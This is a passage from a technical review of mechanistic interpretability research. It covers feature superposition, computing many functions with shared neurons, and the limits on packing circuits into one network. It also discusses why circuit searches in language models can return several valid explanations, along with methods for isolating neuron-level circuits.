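A space with nine dimensions has only nine mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold more than nine features if their directions may overlap a little. For example, nine neurons can be arranged in a square, with 1, 2, 3 in the top row, 4, 5, 6 in the middle and 7, 8, 9 at the bottom. If each row, column and diagonal stands for one feature, the nine neurons hold twelve features, because there are three rows, three columns and six diagonals, counting those that wrap around the edge. An active feature adds 1 to each of its three neurons, and any two features share at most one neuron.

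A feature's reading is the average activation of its three neurons. If only the top row is active, the top row reads 1, the other two rows read 0, and the remaining nine features each read ⅓. These false readings are called interference. A threshold of ½ removes them, but only when a single feature is active. If the top row and the left column are active together, the diagonal through 3, 5 and 7 reads ⅔ and exceeds the threshold even though it is inactive. Superposition therefore relies on sparsity, meaning that few features are active on any one input.

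The nonlinear threshold also affects how well stored features can be recovered. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the extreme case of two features stored in a single dimension. (This is a different Shi from the first author of the study that tested circuits as hypotheses.) A linear read-out can recover at most half of either feature's variance, but a ReLU read-out can recover nearly all of it if the features are rarely active.

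The square also shows that the effect of an ablation depends on whether it removes neurons or a direction. Deleting the top row's three neurons erases that feature and lowers the readings of nine others by a third. Removing the top row's direction from the activations also erases the feature, but lowers the other nine by only a ninth. Removing the direction therefore separates the feature more cleanly, though both methods affect other features. The overlaps shrink in larger spaces. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, compared with ⅓ in the square.

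### Computing with shared neurons

The neurons in the square only store features. Computation in superposition means computing more nonlinear functions than there are neurons. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies computing the AND of every pair of yes-or-no features. A neuron with output ReLU(x + y − 1) computes one AND, so the direct method needs one neuron per pair, or 499,500 neurons for 1,000 features.

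The design connects each neuron to a random subset of the features and gives it a bias of −1, so it responds whenever at least two features in its subset are active. Averaging the neurons that connect to both feature 1 and feature 2 approximates the AND of those features. Say there are 50 such neurons. When both features are active, all 50 respond. When features 1 and 7 are active instead, the right answer is 0, and only the neurons that also connect to feature 7 respond. If there are two of those, the average is 0.04, which is close enough. The subsets must be large enough that every pair of features shares some neurons, and small enough that few neurons connect to any given three features.

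Hänni and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of active features, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of features, m. If the input features are already in superposition, it grows roughly as √m. These results describe the limit of very large networks. The first involves the eighth power of the logarithm, which Shi and colleagues put at about 25 billion for a million features. With an allowed error of 0.1, the formula taken at face value gives 2.5 trillion neurons, more than the 500 billion pairs of features.

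Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide network with random, untrained weights makes all the ANDs readable. So reading an AND from a trained model's activations doesn't show that training produced it or that any later layer uses it. Showing that a later layer uses it requires an intervention.

### Why computing costs more than storing

A layer can store exponentially many sparse features, but it can compute far fewer independent functions of them. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, prove that for a broad class of problems, computing n features takes at least on the order of n log n parameters and √(n log n) neurons. Just storing the features can take as few as log n neurons.

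The bound comes from counting. Suppose a network design must be able to deliver n results in any order, depending on its parameters. There are n! possible orders, so the parameters must hold at least log₂(n!) bits, or about 18 million bits for a million results. The bound contains a square root because a layer that connects N neurons to N others has N² weights.

The bound applies to designs that must handle every task in such a family. A single fixed task can need less, so Hänni and colleagues can compute about m²/2 ANDs with roughly √m neurons without contradicting the bound.

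### Packing whole networks into one

The trick for AND gates extends to arbitrary small networks. Suppose one large network with D neurons per layer stores T circuits, each a small network with d neurons per layer. Td is greater than D, so the circuits can't all have their own neurons. On any input, only k of the circuits run, and the rest receive an input of zero.

A first version of this construction, from 2024, used networks with residual streams. It assigns each circuit a random d-dimensional subspace of the large stream and copies each circuit neuron onto about log D randomly chosen large neurons. Interference enters at two points:

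- When a circuit reads from the stream, its subspace overlaps slightly with those of the active circuits, so it picks up some of their signals.
- When it reads from the neurons, some of its copies may have responded to another circuit.

Averaging over the copies suppresses the second kind, because only a few copies misfire at once. The first kind is larger. If the stream and the neuron layer are equally wide, its squared size is proportional to

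k T d² log D / D².

The circuits work as long as the interference between them stays below the noise they can tolerate. Each of a circuit's matrices has d² weights, and each of the large network's has D². The number of circuits that fit grows with the number of weights in the large network. If each circuit had its own neurons, only D/d circuits would fit, so capacity would grow with the number of neurons. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the circuits still can't have more weights in total than the large network, because it has to store the information in each circuit's weights.

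### Errors that return through inactive circuits

In 2025, a corrected version showed that the original had miscalculated how errors pass from layer to layer, and that the errors would grow too large in a deep network. The problem comes from the inactive circuits, whose activations should be zero but whose weights still process any noise that reaches them.

In the first layer, active circuits leak signals of typical size √(kd/D) into inactive ones. In the next layer, all the inactive circuits can leak noise back, and together they multiply the noise by about √(Td/D). This factor is greater than 1 whenever the circuits have to share neurons. With 557 circuits of width 4 in a network of width 1,000, the noise grows by a factor of about 1.5 per layer, or about 55 over ten layers.

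The new design drops the residual stream and splits each layer into d blocks of D/d neurons. It puts the first neuron of every circuit in the first block, the second in the second block, and so on. Neurons in the same circuit, which are often active together, therefore never overlap. Within a block, each circuit neuron gets S copies, and no two circuits share more than one large neuron. The square of nine neurons is such a block, with three copies for each of twelve circuits. The design also reshuffles the assignments at every layer so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with one another.

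The large network's weight matrix is then a sum with one term per circuit,

W = Σₜ Eₜ wₜ Uₜ.

Uₜ recovers circuit t's activations by averaging its copies, the circuit's own weight matrix wₜ multiplies those activations, and Eₜ writes the result to the circuit's copies in the next layer.

The most important change is a new requirement, that an inactive circuit must turn small inputs into exactly zero. ReLU makes this possible because its output is flat below zero. Neurons that serve only inactive circuits then stay off, and noise can pass only through the small fraction that active circuits are using. The typical error in an active circuit at layer l, from the second layer on, falls to about

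√((l − 1) k T d² / D²).

To keep the error small for every circuit on every input, not just on average, the number of circuits can be at most about

T_max ≈ D² / (k² d²),

up to logarithmic factors. T_max is the largest number of circuits that fit, D the number of neurons per layer in the large network, d the number in each circuit, and k the number of circuits that run at once. Capacity still grows with the number of weights, but it falls with the square of k.

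| Circuits running at once (k) | D² / (k² d²), with D = 1,000 and d = 4 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62,500 |
| 4 | 3,906 |
| 10 | 625 |
| 16 | 244 |

Without any sharing, 250 circuits would fit. The advantage of superposition therefore disappears when about 16 circuits run at the same time, or √(D/d) in general. These estimates leave out constant and logarithmic factors, so only the trend is reliable.

### Knowing which circuits are on

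A later experiment tested the construction in a six-layer network with weights set by hand. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits of width 4, with six copies of each circuit neuron. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle five times in a row.

Plain rotations don't meet the new requirement, since rotating a small error only gives an equally small error in another direction. Each circuit therefore carries an on-indicator, α, which should be 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it isn't, and which blocks the rotation when it is 0. Two ReLUs clean it up at every layer:

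α_new = ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

Any value below 0.25 becomes 0, and any value above 0.75 becomes 1.

The table shows how many of the five rotations beat a simple baseline, which guesses the average vector every time.

| Circuits running at once | Rotations that beat guessing, on average | Rotations for which every circuit beat guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 |

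The errors matched the theory while they were small, then grew much faster. The failures seem to start with the on-indicators of inactive circuits. When noise pushes one of these indicators above 0.25, its circuit begins to switch on and adds more noise, which switches on other inactive circuits. The bottleneck is therefore keeping track of which circuits should be active.

A network could use more neurons for the indicators. It could also compute early which circuits it needs and pass that information along, but this fails if later circuits depend on earlier results. The features for known and unknown entities that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma 2 might serve a similar purpose, since they help determine whether the recall circuit gets its input.

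The network held 557 circuits, about twice as many as it could have held without sharing but far fewer than the 62,500 given by the simplified formula. The assignment scheme couldn't place more than 557 with six copies each, but the errors suggest that many more wouldn't have worked anyway. Extra layers for error correction might help, but they would make the network deeper.

### Dense circuits in a trained network

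These designs show what weights can compute, but training may find something else. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons to compute all 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 features, three of which were active at a time.

The network learned to compute the ANDs, but differently from how Hänni and colleagues proposed. Every neuron in the trained network takes input from every feature, with a weight of about 0.1 or about −0.25, and contributes to every AND, whereas each neuron in their proposal takes no input from most of the features.

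For any two features, x and y, the neurons fall into four groups according to which weight they have for each. The table shows each group's output with a bias of 0.05, ignoring interference from other features.

| Group of neurons | Neither active | Only x active | Only y active | Both active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both weights positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B1: only x's weight positive | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
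| B2: only y's weight positive | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| C: both weights negative | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Read-out: 4 × (A − B1 − B2 + C) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last row is exactly x AND y. Each pair of features divides the same neurons into four groups differently, so the ANDs share neurons but have different read-outs. Averaging over many neurons in each group reduces the interference.

Newgas estimates that with s active features and N neurons, the variance of the dense circuit's error is proportional to s²/N. For the sparse design it is about s/(√N log² m), where m is the number of features. The dense circuit has more noise in each neuron but averages over many more neurons, so it has less error when s is small. Weight decay also favours spreading a computation over many small weights. The network did not give each AND its own neuron, even when it had enough neurons to do so. With 10 or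 more active features, it began to learn poorer solutions, such as adding the two features instead of computing their AND.

The study shows that ordinary training can produce a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, using every neuron for every function. Each feature had its own input, so the study doesn't show that networks do this when their inputs are already in superposition. Weights were also plentiful, with 10 million in the read-out layer alone. A network whose first-layer weights stayed random developed a similar read-out, so random mixing, rather than a circuit formed by training, may account for much of the computation.

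A one-layer model also avoids the problem that required the 2025 correction, because noise from inactive circuits returns only in the second layer. In preliminary experiments with other one-layer models, circuits again spread over most of the neurons, but they used few neurons once the researchers added noise to the input to imitate a later layer. The dense solution is therefore strong evidence against assuming that learned circuits are sparse, but it tells us little about deep networks.

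### Sparse codes and a false alarm

In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons on another toy task, outputting the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Its loss was lower than if it had computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest, so it seemed to be computing in superposition. That result was misleading, but the task later gave a useful one.

In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to a flaw in the setup. The network's embedding mixed a little of each input into the targets for the others, and the network reduced its loss by fitting that mixture. When they removed the mixing, the advantage disappeared. A network trained on mixed targets also lost its advantage as soon as they trained it further on unmixed ones.

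In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then got the intended result by removing the source of the mixing and changing the loss from the average squared error to the average fourth power of the error. Suppose a network can either compute one function perfectly and leave an error of 1 on another, or leave an error of 0.8 on both. The first option has the lower average squared error (0.5 against 0.64), but the second has the lower average fourth power (0.41 against 0.5), so the new loss favours computing both functions imperfectly over dropping one.

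With squared error, their network computed only half of the functions. With the error raised to the fourth power, it computed all 100 about equally well, and the loss was about 28 times lower than for a network that drops half of them. Each function had a code of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 codes, much like a larger version of the square. To test the codes, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations produced by one input onto the neurons of another input's code. In every pair they tested, the largest output was then the one for the second input.

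This network has the sparse form that the theory predicts, although it too has only one layer. Training can therefore produce either sparse or dense sharing. The studies differ in task, loss and regularisation, so they don't show which of these determines the outcome. The forum post *computation in superposition two handcrafted models* reports an intermediate result on a third toy task, recognising valid pairs of first and last names, where a trained network only partly used the mechanism of a handcrafted one.

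### Signs of error correction in language models

Evidence from language models is less direct. If these models compute in superposition, they should suppress small amounts of interference while still responding to real features. The same two researchers tested this in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) by altering the residual stream in an early layer of six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters and measuring the change near the end of each model. The alterations had little effect until they passed a certain size.

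That size depended on the direction. The researchers constructed likely feature directions from pairs of sentences that differed in one respect, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home", and compared each direction with mixtures of two. They measured the difference with an exponent, p, which is 2 if a mixture has the same effect as a pure direction, after allowing for how sensitive the model is to each. A larger p means the model responds more to pure directions than to mixtures.

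The median exponent p was 2.30 for the directions built from sentence pairs and about 2.0 for random ones. In a toy model with known features, it was between 3 and 3.4. An exponent of 2.3 is a small effect, since an equal mixture needs to be only about 5% larger than a pure direction to have the same impact. The true effect may be bigger, because the estimated directions probably don't match the model's features exactly, and such mismatches lowered p in the toy model.

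The results fit the theory, but they don't show that any circuits share neurons. The models might, for instance, pull unusual activations back towards typical ones without correcting individual features.

### Separate in the weights but not in the neurons

In the corrected construction, a circuit is one term in the sum that makes up the weight matrix. Subtracting that term deletes the circuit, leaves the other circuits' weights unchanged, and removes a source of noise. Keeping only that term would leave a network that does only that circuit's job. By these two tests, the circuits are nearly perfect subroutines.

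Removing neurons makes the same circuits look badly entangled. In a network the size of the one in the rotation experiment, each circuit uses 24 neurons per layer, and each neuron serves about 13 circuits. If one circuit's neurons were deleted, roughly 75 other circuits would each lose one of their six copies. Removing the whole layer, as researchers do when they ablate an MLP block, would disable all 557 circuits. This could explain Li and Subramani's finding that circuits made of whole blocks were hardly specific to their tasks, though a computation that the tasks share would explain it equally well.

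Subtracting a term requires knowing what it is, as the designer of a handmade network does. The same matrix can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so methods that search a trained network's weights for such terms need a further criterion for choosing among these sums.

Even the right division into circuits holds only while the noise stays below the threshold, where the interaction term between two circuits is close to zero. Above the threshold, running one circuit can switch on or corrupt another. Two circuits can therefore be independent when tested together but interfere when a third is running. A test on short prompts that each need one skill could miss this interference.

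Real models may be far below the theoretical limit. Much of what they memorise isn't independent. All the facts whose answer is "Paris", for example, could share a single lookup circuit, because they have the same output. Very early attempts to split the weights of models such as GPT-2 small into simple parts have rarely found more parts in a layer than the layer has neurons. If later work confirms this, these models contain far fewer circuits than their weights could store, and interference may be less of an obstacle to separating them.

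## Several circuits for one task, and several explanations of one behaviour

A search among heads and MLP blocks can find more than one circuit for the same task, just as a weight matrix can be written as a sum of parts in infinitely many ways. This can happen for two reasons. The model may use one mechanism for some examples of the task and another for the rest, in which case it is correct to report several circuits. Or several circuits may pass the same tests on the same examples, and we can't tell from those tests which one describes the model.

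### Tasks that contain several mechanisms

The usual search can't reveal that examples differ, because it averages each edge's score over the whole dataset before choosing edges. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tried it on an even mix of two clearly different tasks, addition and entity binding. In an entity-binding question, the model might read that the key is in box D and the rose is in box C, and then have to name the contents of box D. The search used EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and kept the top 5% of edges.

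| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither separate circuit works on the other's task, but the mixed circuit does at least as well as each of them on its own task. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% are in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit blends two mechanisms, which can't be detected from its faithfulness. It matches the addition circuit's score with only 43% of that circuit's edges, so more than half of the addition circuit's edges could be removed or replaced.

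Rai and colleagues then looked for the same diversity within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For example, some variants had three people instead of two in the indirect-object sentences, or letters in place of names. For each pair of variants, they tested whether the circuit for one did about as well on the other as the other's own circuit, allowing for sampling noise.

| Task | Transfer both ways | One way | Neither way |
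|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs, in three models | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only the last column is strong evidence of different mechanisms. One-way transfer can mean that a harder variant needs everything the easier one needs and more. In Llama, for instance, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two did not work for three. The totals mostly reflect entity binding, which accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs.

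Some of these circuits may also lack sharp boundaries. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. But both transfer and edge overlap declined gradually as the positions got further apart, so it is hard to say where one mechanism ends and another begins.

### Grouping the examples before the search

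Rai and colleagues address this by sorting the examples first. For each example, they record which edges carry 99% of the total attribution score, compress that record to 20 numbers, and use a clustering algorithm to group examples with similar records. They then run an ordinary circuit search on each group.

In GPT-2 small, the algorithm divided a mixture of indirect-object sentences and repeated sequences into seven groups without seeing task labels, and every group contained examples of only one task. The circuits from these groups worked on their own task and mostly scored near zero on the other. When the researchers split the same examples at random, each group's circuit worked on both tasks.

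The method gave less clear results within a task. For the seven pairs of variants with no transfer in either direction, between 87% and 100% of the examples fell into groups dominated by one variant, compared with 50% under random assignment. The circuits from those groups divided clearly between the variants in four of the seven cases and weakly in a fifth, while circuits from random groups divided in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than random grouping. The researchers had to set the number of groups themselves in these tests, because the automatic estimate was too high.

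They therefore treat the groups as hypotheses. Two examples may have similar attribution patterns because they share a format. The patterns also depend on the attribution method, which mattered more than the task in Li and Subramani's comparison. Researchers still have to check whether a group's circuit fails on examples outside the group, and then work out what the group's examples have in common.

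### Counting the explanations of a small network

Even when a network uses one mechanism for all examples, more than one explanation of that mechanism may pass the accepted tests. Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine a single set of parameter values. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the standards of circuit research similarly determine a single explanation. They chose networks small enough to try nearly every candidate.

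Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible subnetwork by itself, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each of these 85 circuits as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations. They found an average of 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

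The same neurons can be labelled in more than one way. Suppose two neurons both have the activation a + b, which is 0, 1 or 2. Each is an OR gate if 1 and 2 both count as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 does. XOR means "OR but not AND", so either neuron can be called the OR gate and the other the AND gate.

Méloux and colleagues also took the reverse approach, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that correspond to their intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons altered the output exactly as changing the step alters the algorithm's result. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so even this causal test didn't single out one algorithm.

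As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. The number fell when a network had to learn up to four gates at once, perhaps because fewer of its parts were idle. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Those layers were only three neurons wide, so this extends the result to more realistic data but hardly to large circuits.

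### Two nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, also found more than one circuit for the same task, in a pretrained language model. (This Chen is not the first author of the study of AND, OR and ADDER gates.) They trained a mask to select edges of GPT-2 small for the indirect-object task, with all other edges set to zero, and then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing edges. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and each ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared only 96 edges, an intersection over union of 4.1%, which is about twice what random sets of those sizes would give.

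In Chen and colleagues' experiments, deleting the first circuit leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet accuracy falls to 46%, roughly what guessing between the two names would give. This casts doubt on their conclusion that both circuits are active in normal operation and that each supports the task independently. The second circuit can do the task when the rest of the network is switched off, but the 93% of it left after the deletion can't do so with the rest of the network running. Either the few edges it shares with the first circuit are essential, or the network's other remaining edges interfere.

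Only 11 edges occurred in all 20 circuits found this way, though that is far more than chance would produce. Those 11 edges alone gave over 90% accuracy, and just three of them gave 86.7%. These three run from the input to the first MLP block, from that block to the values of one late attention head, and from that head to the output.

This head is the copy-suppression head that McDougall and colleagues studied, which lowers the logit of the right answer in the intact model. It probably succeeds in isolation because, with nothing feeding its queries and keys, it attends equally to every position, and so suppresses "John", which occurs twice, more than "Mary", which occurs once. If so, the three edges solve the task by a shortcut that the full model doesn't rely on, and accuracy in isolation is a poor guide to how the model works.

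The three edges also show how the two sources of multiplicity can combine. When Chen and colleagues excluded these edges from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task. When they split the sentences by the order in which the names first appear, they found good circuits for each half without those edges, so the edges had seemed indispensable only because the dataset pooled two kinds of sentence.

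### The cost of finding a smallest circuit

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that finding the smallest circuit, an obvious way to choose among several, is intractable in general for networks made of MLP layers, with single neurons as the units.

| Question about a network | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the network's output on one input? | NP-complete |
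| Is there one that gives the network's output on every input? | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| How many such circuits are there for one input? | #P-complete |
| Can ablating at most u neurons change the output on one input? | NP-complete |
| Does the output survive every ablation of up to k neurons from a chosen group? | Feasible if the group is small |
| Which circuit works, and what is one neuron it can't lose? (one input) | Polynomial time |

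NP-complete means that anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly, here by running it once, but no known algorithm always finds one in time polynomial in the network's size. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. When the circuit has to work on every input, even checking a proposed circuit requires ruling out every possible counterexample. The problem remains hard if the network's depth is limited, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

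The last question in the table is easy because it has a weaker requirement. One can start with the whole network and remove neurons in any order until the output changes. The circuit just before the last removal works, and the neuron removed last is necessary to it. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit quasi-minimal, since its other neurons may be superfluous. They suggest that ACDC, which also removes one part at a time, tends to find circuits of this kind, which would explain why its results are useful but often too large and variable between settings.

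These results concern the worst case. If the common belief is right, no fast method works on every network, but the networks people train could be among the easier ones. The question about one input can also be translated into satisfiability, another NP-complete problem, and existing solvers often succeed on large practical cases of it. Adolfi and colleagues doubt that trained networks are among the easier ones because circuit searches have had mixed results so far, although weak search methods may partly explain those results. How hard it is to find a smallest circuit also doesn't determine how many there are, since a network might have only one that nobody can find or thousands that are easy to find.

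### Different circuits, same computation

One argument is that having several explanations does no harm if they are equivalent. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different quantities but make identical predictions. The neurons with activation a + b are a similar case. Each carries enough information for both OR and AND, so the rival labellings are two partial descriptions of the same thing.

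In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested the reply on language models. They used ACDC to extract 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five Pythia models, using common words for some and rarer words for others. Circuits for different word frequencies had different edges, but two runs at the same frequency differed almost as much, with an overlap only 0.01 to 0.03 higher. The different edges are therefore weak evidence of specialised mechanisms.

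The functional tests supported the same conclusion. When the researchers added the edges found for only one frequency to the edges common to all, accuracy at the other frequencies rose 81% to 97% as much as at the original one. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their method could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components. The circuits they found for the two rules differed in both structure and function. On the copying task, they could still have missed advantages of one to three percentage points, or specialisation in features inside a component.

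This is good evidence that some differences between circuits are by-products of the search, but it doesn't justify assuming that circuits are equivalent elsewhere. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports alternative circuits that are not functionally interchangeable, and the seven pairs of variants in Rai and colleagues' study failed the transfer test in both directions. Edge overlap alone wouldn't have distinguished interchangeable circuits from these failed pairs. The failed pairs had a median overlap of 0.45, while the largest Pythia model's interchangeable circuits overlapped by less than 0.4.

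### Narrowing the choice with stricter tests

Some disagreements disappear once researchers state their question exactly. Miller and colleagues retested the indirect-object circuit, whose published faithfulness is 87%. Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the median score well above 100%, while ablating at every word position lowered it. The order of averaging also affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%, but averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%.

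No fixed correction works for such choices, because their effect can go in either direction. In the Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping all of a selected component's outgoing edges, instead of only the chosen ones, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. On the indirect-object circuit, however, the edge-level test gave the higher score.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Under mean ablation, the indirect-object circuit only has to choose the right name, while under zero ablation it must also include the components that make the model produce a name at all. They demonstrated this on two transformers compiled from hand-written programs. Three search methods had seemed to miss parts of the known circuits because those parts carried the same information for every input, so swapping activations between inputs couldn't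 reveal them. When the researchers used the same type of ablation to define the correct circuits and to search for them, all three methods recovered the circuits perfectly.

The choice of replacement value matters for single neurons too. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) set 12 neurons in a small Qwen3 model to zero while it answered questions about capitals, and the model's preference for the right answer fell by 27%. Replacing the same neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. The neurons supply a nearly constant signal that the answer depends on, and there is no sign that they carry the fact being asked about.

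Setting stricter requirements for a circuit also reduces the number of candidates, though not to one. Chen and colleagues compared circuits from repeated runs of a pruning method. The lowest overlap between two runs was 0.06 when a circuit only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when it had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they question whether one extra node is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

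Statistical tests can at least detect unnecessary edges in a circuit. Shi and colleagues added random paths to a circuit and measured how much difference removing one of the added edges made. Removing an edge that belongs in the circuit should make a bigger difference. By this standard, the indirect-object circuit and a circuit for choosing a later year both contained unnecessary edges, and about 20% of the first and 50% of the second could be removed without much loss. Two of their other tests are weaker than they look, because a circuit passes if the test doesn't detect a difference, and the researchers didn't measure how often a flawed circuit would pass.

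Newer methods offer guarantees about the circuits they find. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) treats a circuit as an estimate that varies with the sampled inputs, and notes that researchers seldom report this uncertainty. *Certified Circuits* (2026) addresses it by running the search on random subsets of the dataset and leaving unclear components undecided. The resulting circuit provably stays the same under a limited number of changes to the dataset. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses network verification to prove that a circuit holds over a continuous range of inputs or replacement values, and that it is minimal in one of several senses. Its theory centres on monotonicity, roughly the condition that adding parts to a working circuit doesn't break it. The indirect-object circuit may violate this condition, since Shi and colleagues found that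 removing edges sometimes raised its faithfulness and sometimes lowered it.

A stable circuit needn't be the only one. A method could return the same one of the 85 XOR circuits every time, and the other 84 would still be just as valid.

### Redundancy in the network itself

Stricter tests shouldn't remove every alternative, because some alternatives, such as interchangeable heads at an OR gate, reflect what the network does.

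Yavuz looked for such alternatives within small groups of neurons in three models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The models answered two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero Simba and then to the villain Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the activations they had when the model answered only the first step. In 28 of 32 cases, this made the model prefer the first step's answer ("Simba") to the final answer ("Scar"). The same change to randomly chosen neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. This is possible only for small groups, since 40 neurons would have about a trillion subsets.

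In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each reverse the preference. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original preference was weak, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was strong. The pattern is tentative because Yavuz chose the line between weak and strong after seeing some of the data, but it would appear if the neurons' effects simply added up. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the logit difference by 0.5. If the right answer leads by 2, any five neurons reverse the preference, and there are many ways to pick two separate groups of five. If it leads by 4, a reversal takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine must overlap.

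The measured effects were close to additive, although the effect of a group was about a fifth smaller than the sum of its members' separate effects. These alternatives therefore don't require a set of backup circuits. They can arise wherever many small contributions add up to more than a threshold. In the example, there are hundreds of correct ways to say which neurons are responsible for the answer, but only one correct account of how much each neuron contributes.

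## Methods for isolating, recombining or training separable circuits

Yavuz could measure how much each of 12 neurons contributed to an answer, but the neurons did not divide naturally into circuits. Other units might divide more naturally, and if none do, researchers can train a new network to have separate circuits. Both approaches have produced circuits that look more like subroutines than groups of attention heads do. With either approach, the question is how much of the separation was already in the network and how much the method created.

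### Replacing MLP blocks with a stand-in

The attribution graphs that Lindsey and colleagues used to trace the path from Dallas to Austin depend on a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP blocks. Each feature reads the input of one block and helps predict the output of that block and all later ones. Training rewards accurate predictions that use few active features.

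Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied circuit tracing to GPT-2 small, with 49,152 features for each of the 12 layers. The best transcoder had a token accuracy of 59%, which is in line with Anthropic's results but far from a perfect imitation. To explain a particular prompt, researchers therefore add the difference between each block's real output and the transcoder's prediction to the graph as an error node. If a block writes 10 in some direction and the features account for 7, an error node supplies the other 3, and the graph doesn't show what produced them.

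Goodfire chose a task with a known mechanism, completing "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found in 2023 that certain MLP neurons raise the logits of years after the given one and lower those of earlier years. Some transcoder features did this less neatly. One of the most influential features promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it favoured 62 even when the starting year was 90. Another worked only for starting years from 6 to 14, and Goodfire suspects that similar features cover other ranges. A third promoted small numbers, which is wrong for this task.

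If Goodfire is right about the ranges, the transcoder can split one general rule in the model into a collection of special cases. A graph for a single prompt would then show only the cases that apply to that prompt. Goodfire also selected its features using one prompt, and suggests that combining scores from many prompts might give a cleaner circuit.

### Circuits made of the model's own neurons

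A circuit of neurons needs no error nodes, because it uses the model's own units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested such circuits on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for instance, the model should prefer "are" to "is". They ranked MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the difference between the two verbs' logits, kept the highest-ranked and set the rest to their average activations.

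Keeping only about 200 neurons preserved almost the whole logit difference, and removing them eliminated almost all of it. This count includes a neuron twice if it matters at two word positions. On a version of the Dallas question, small groups of neurons represented separate steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

Earlier neuron circuits were much larger, partly because researchers used the entries of an MLP block's output vector as units. Arora and colleagues used the hidden neurons inside the block instead, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They suggest the circuits shrank because the block applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, whereas nothing makes a single entry of the output vector a natural unit. They also ranked the neurons with RelP, one of the two methods Li and Subramani compared.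 With both changes, the circuits were about as small as those made of sparse-autoencoder features.

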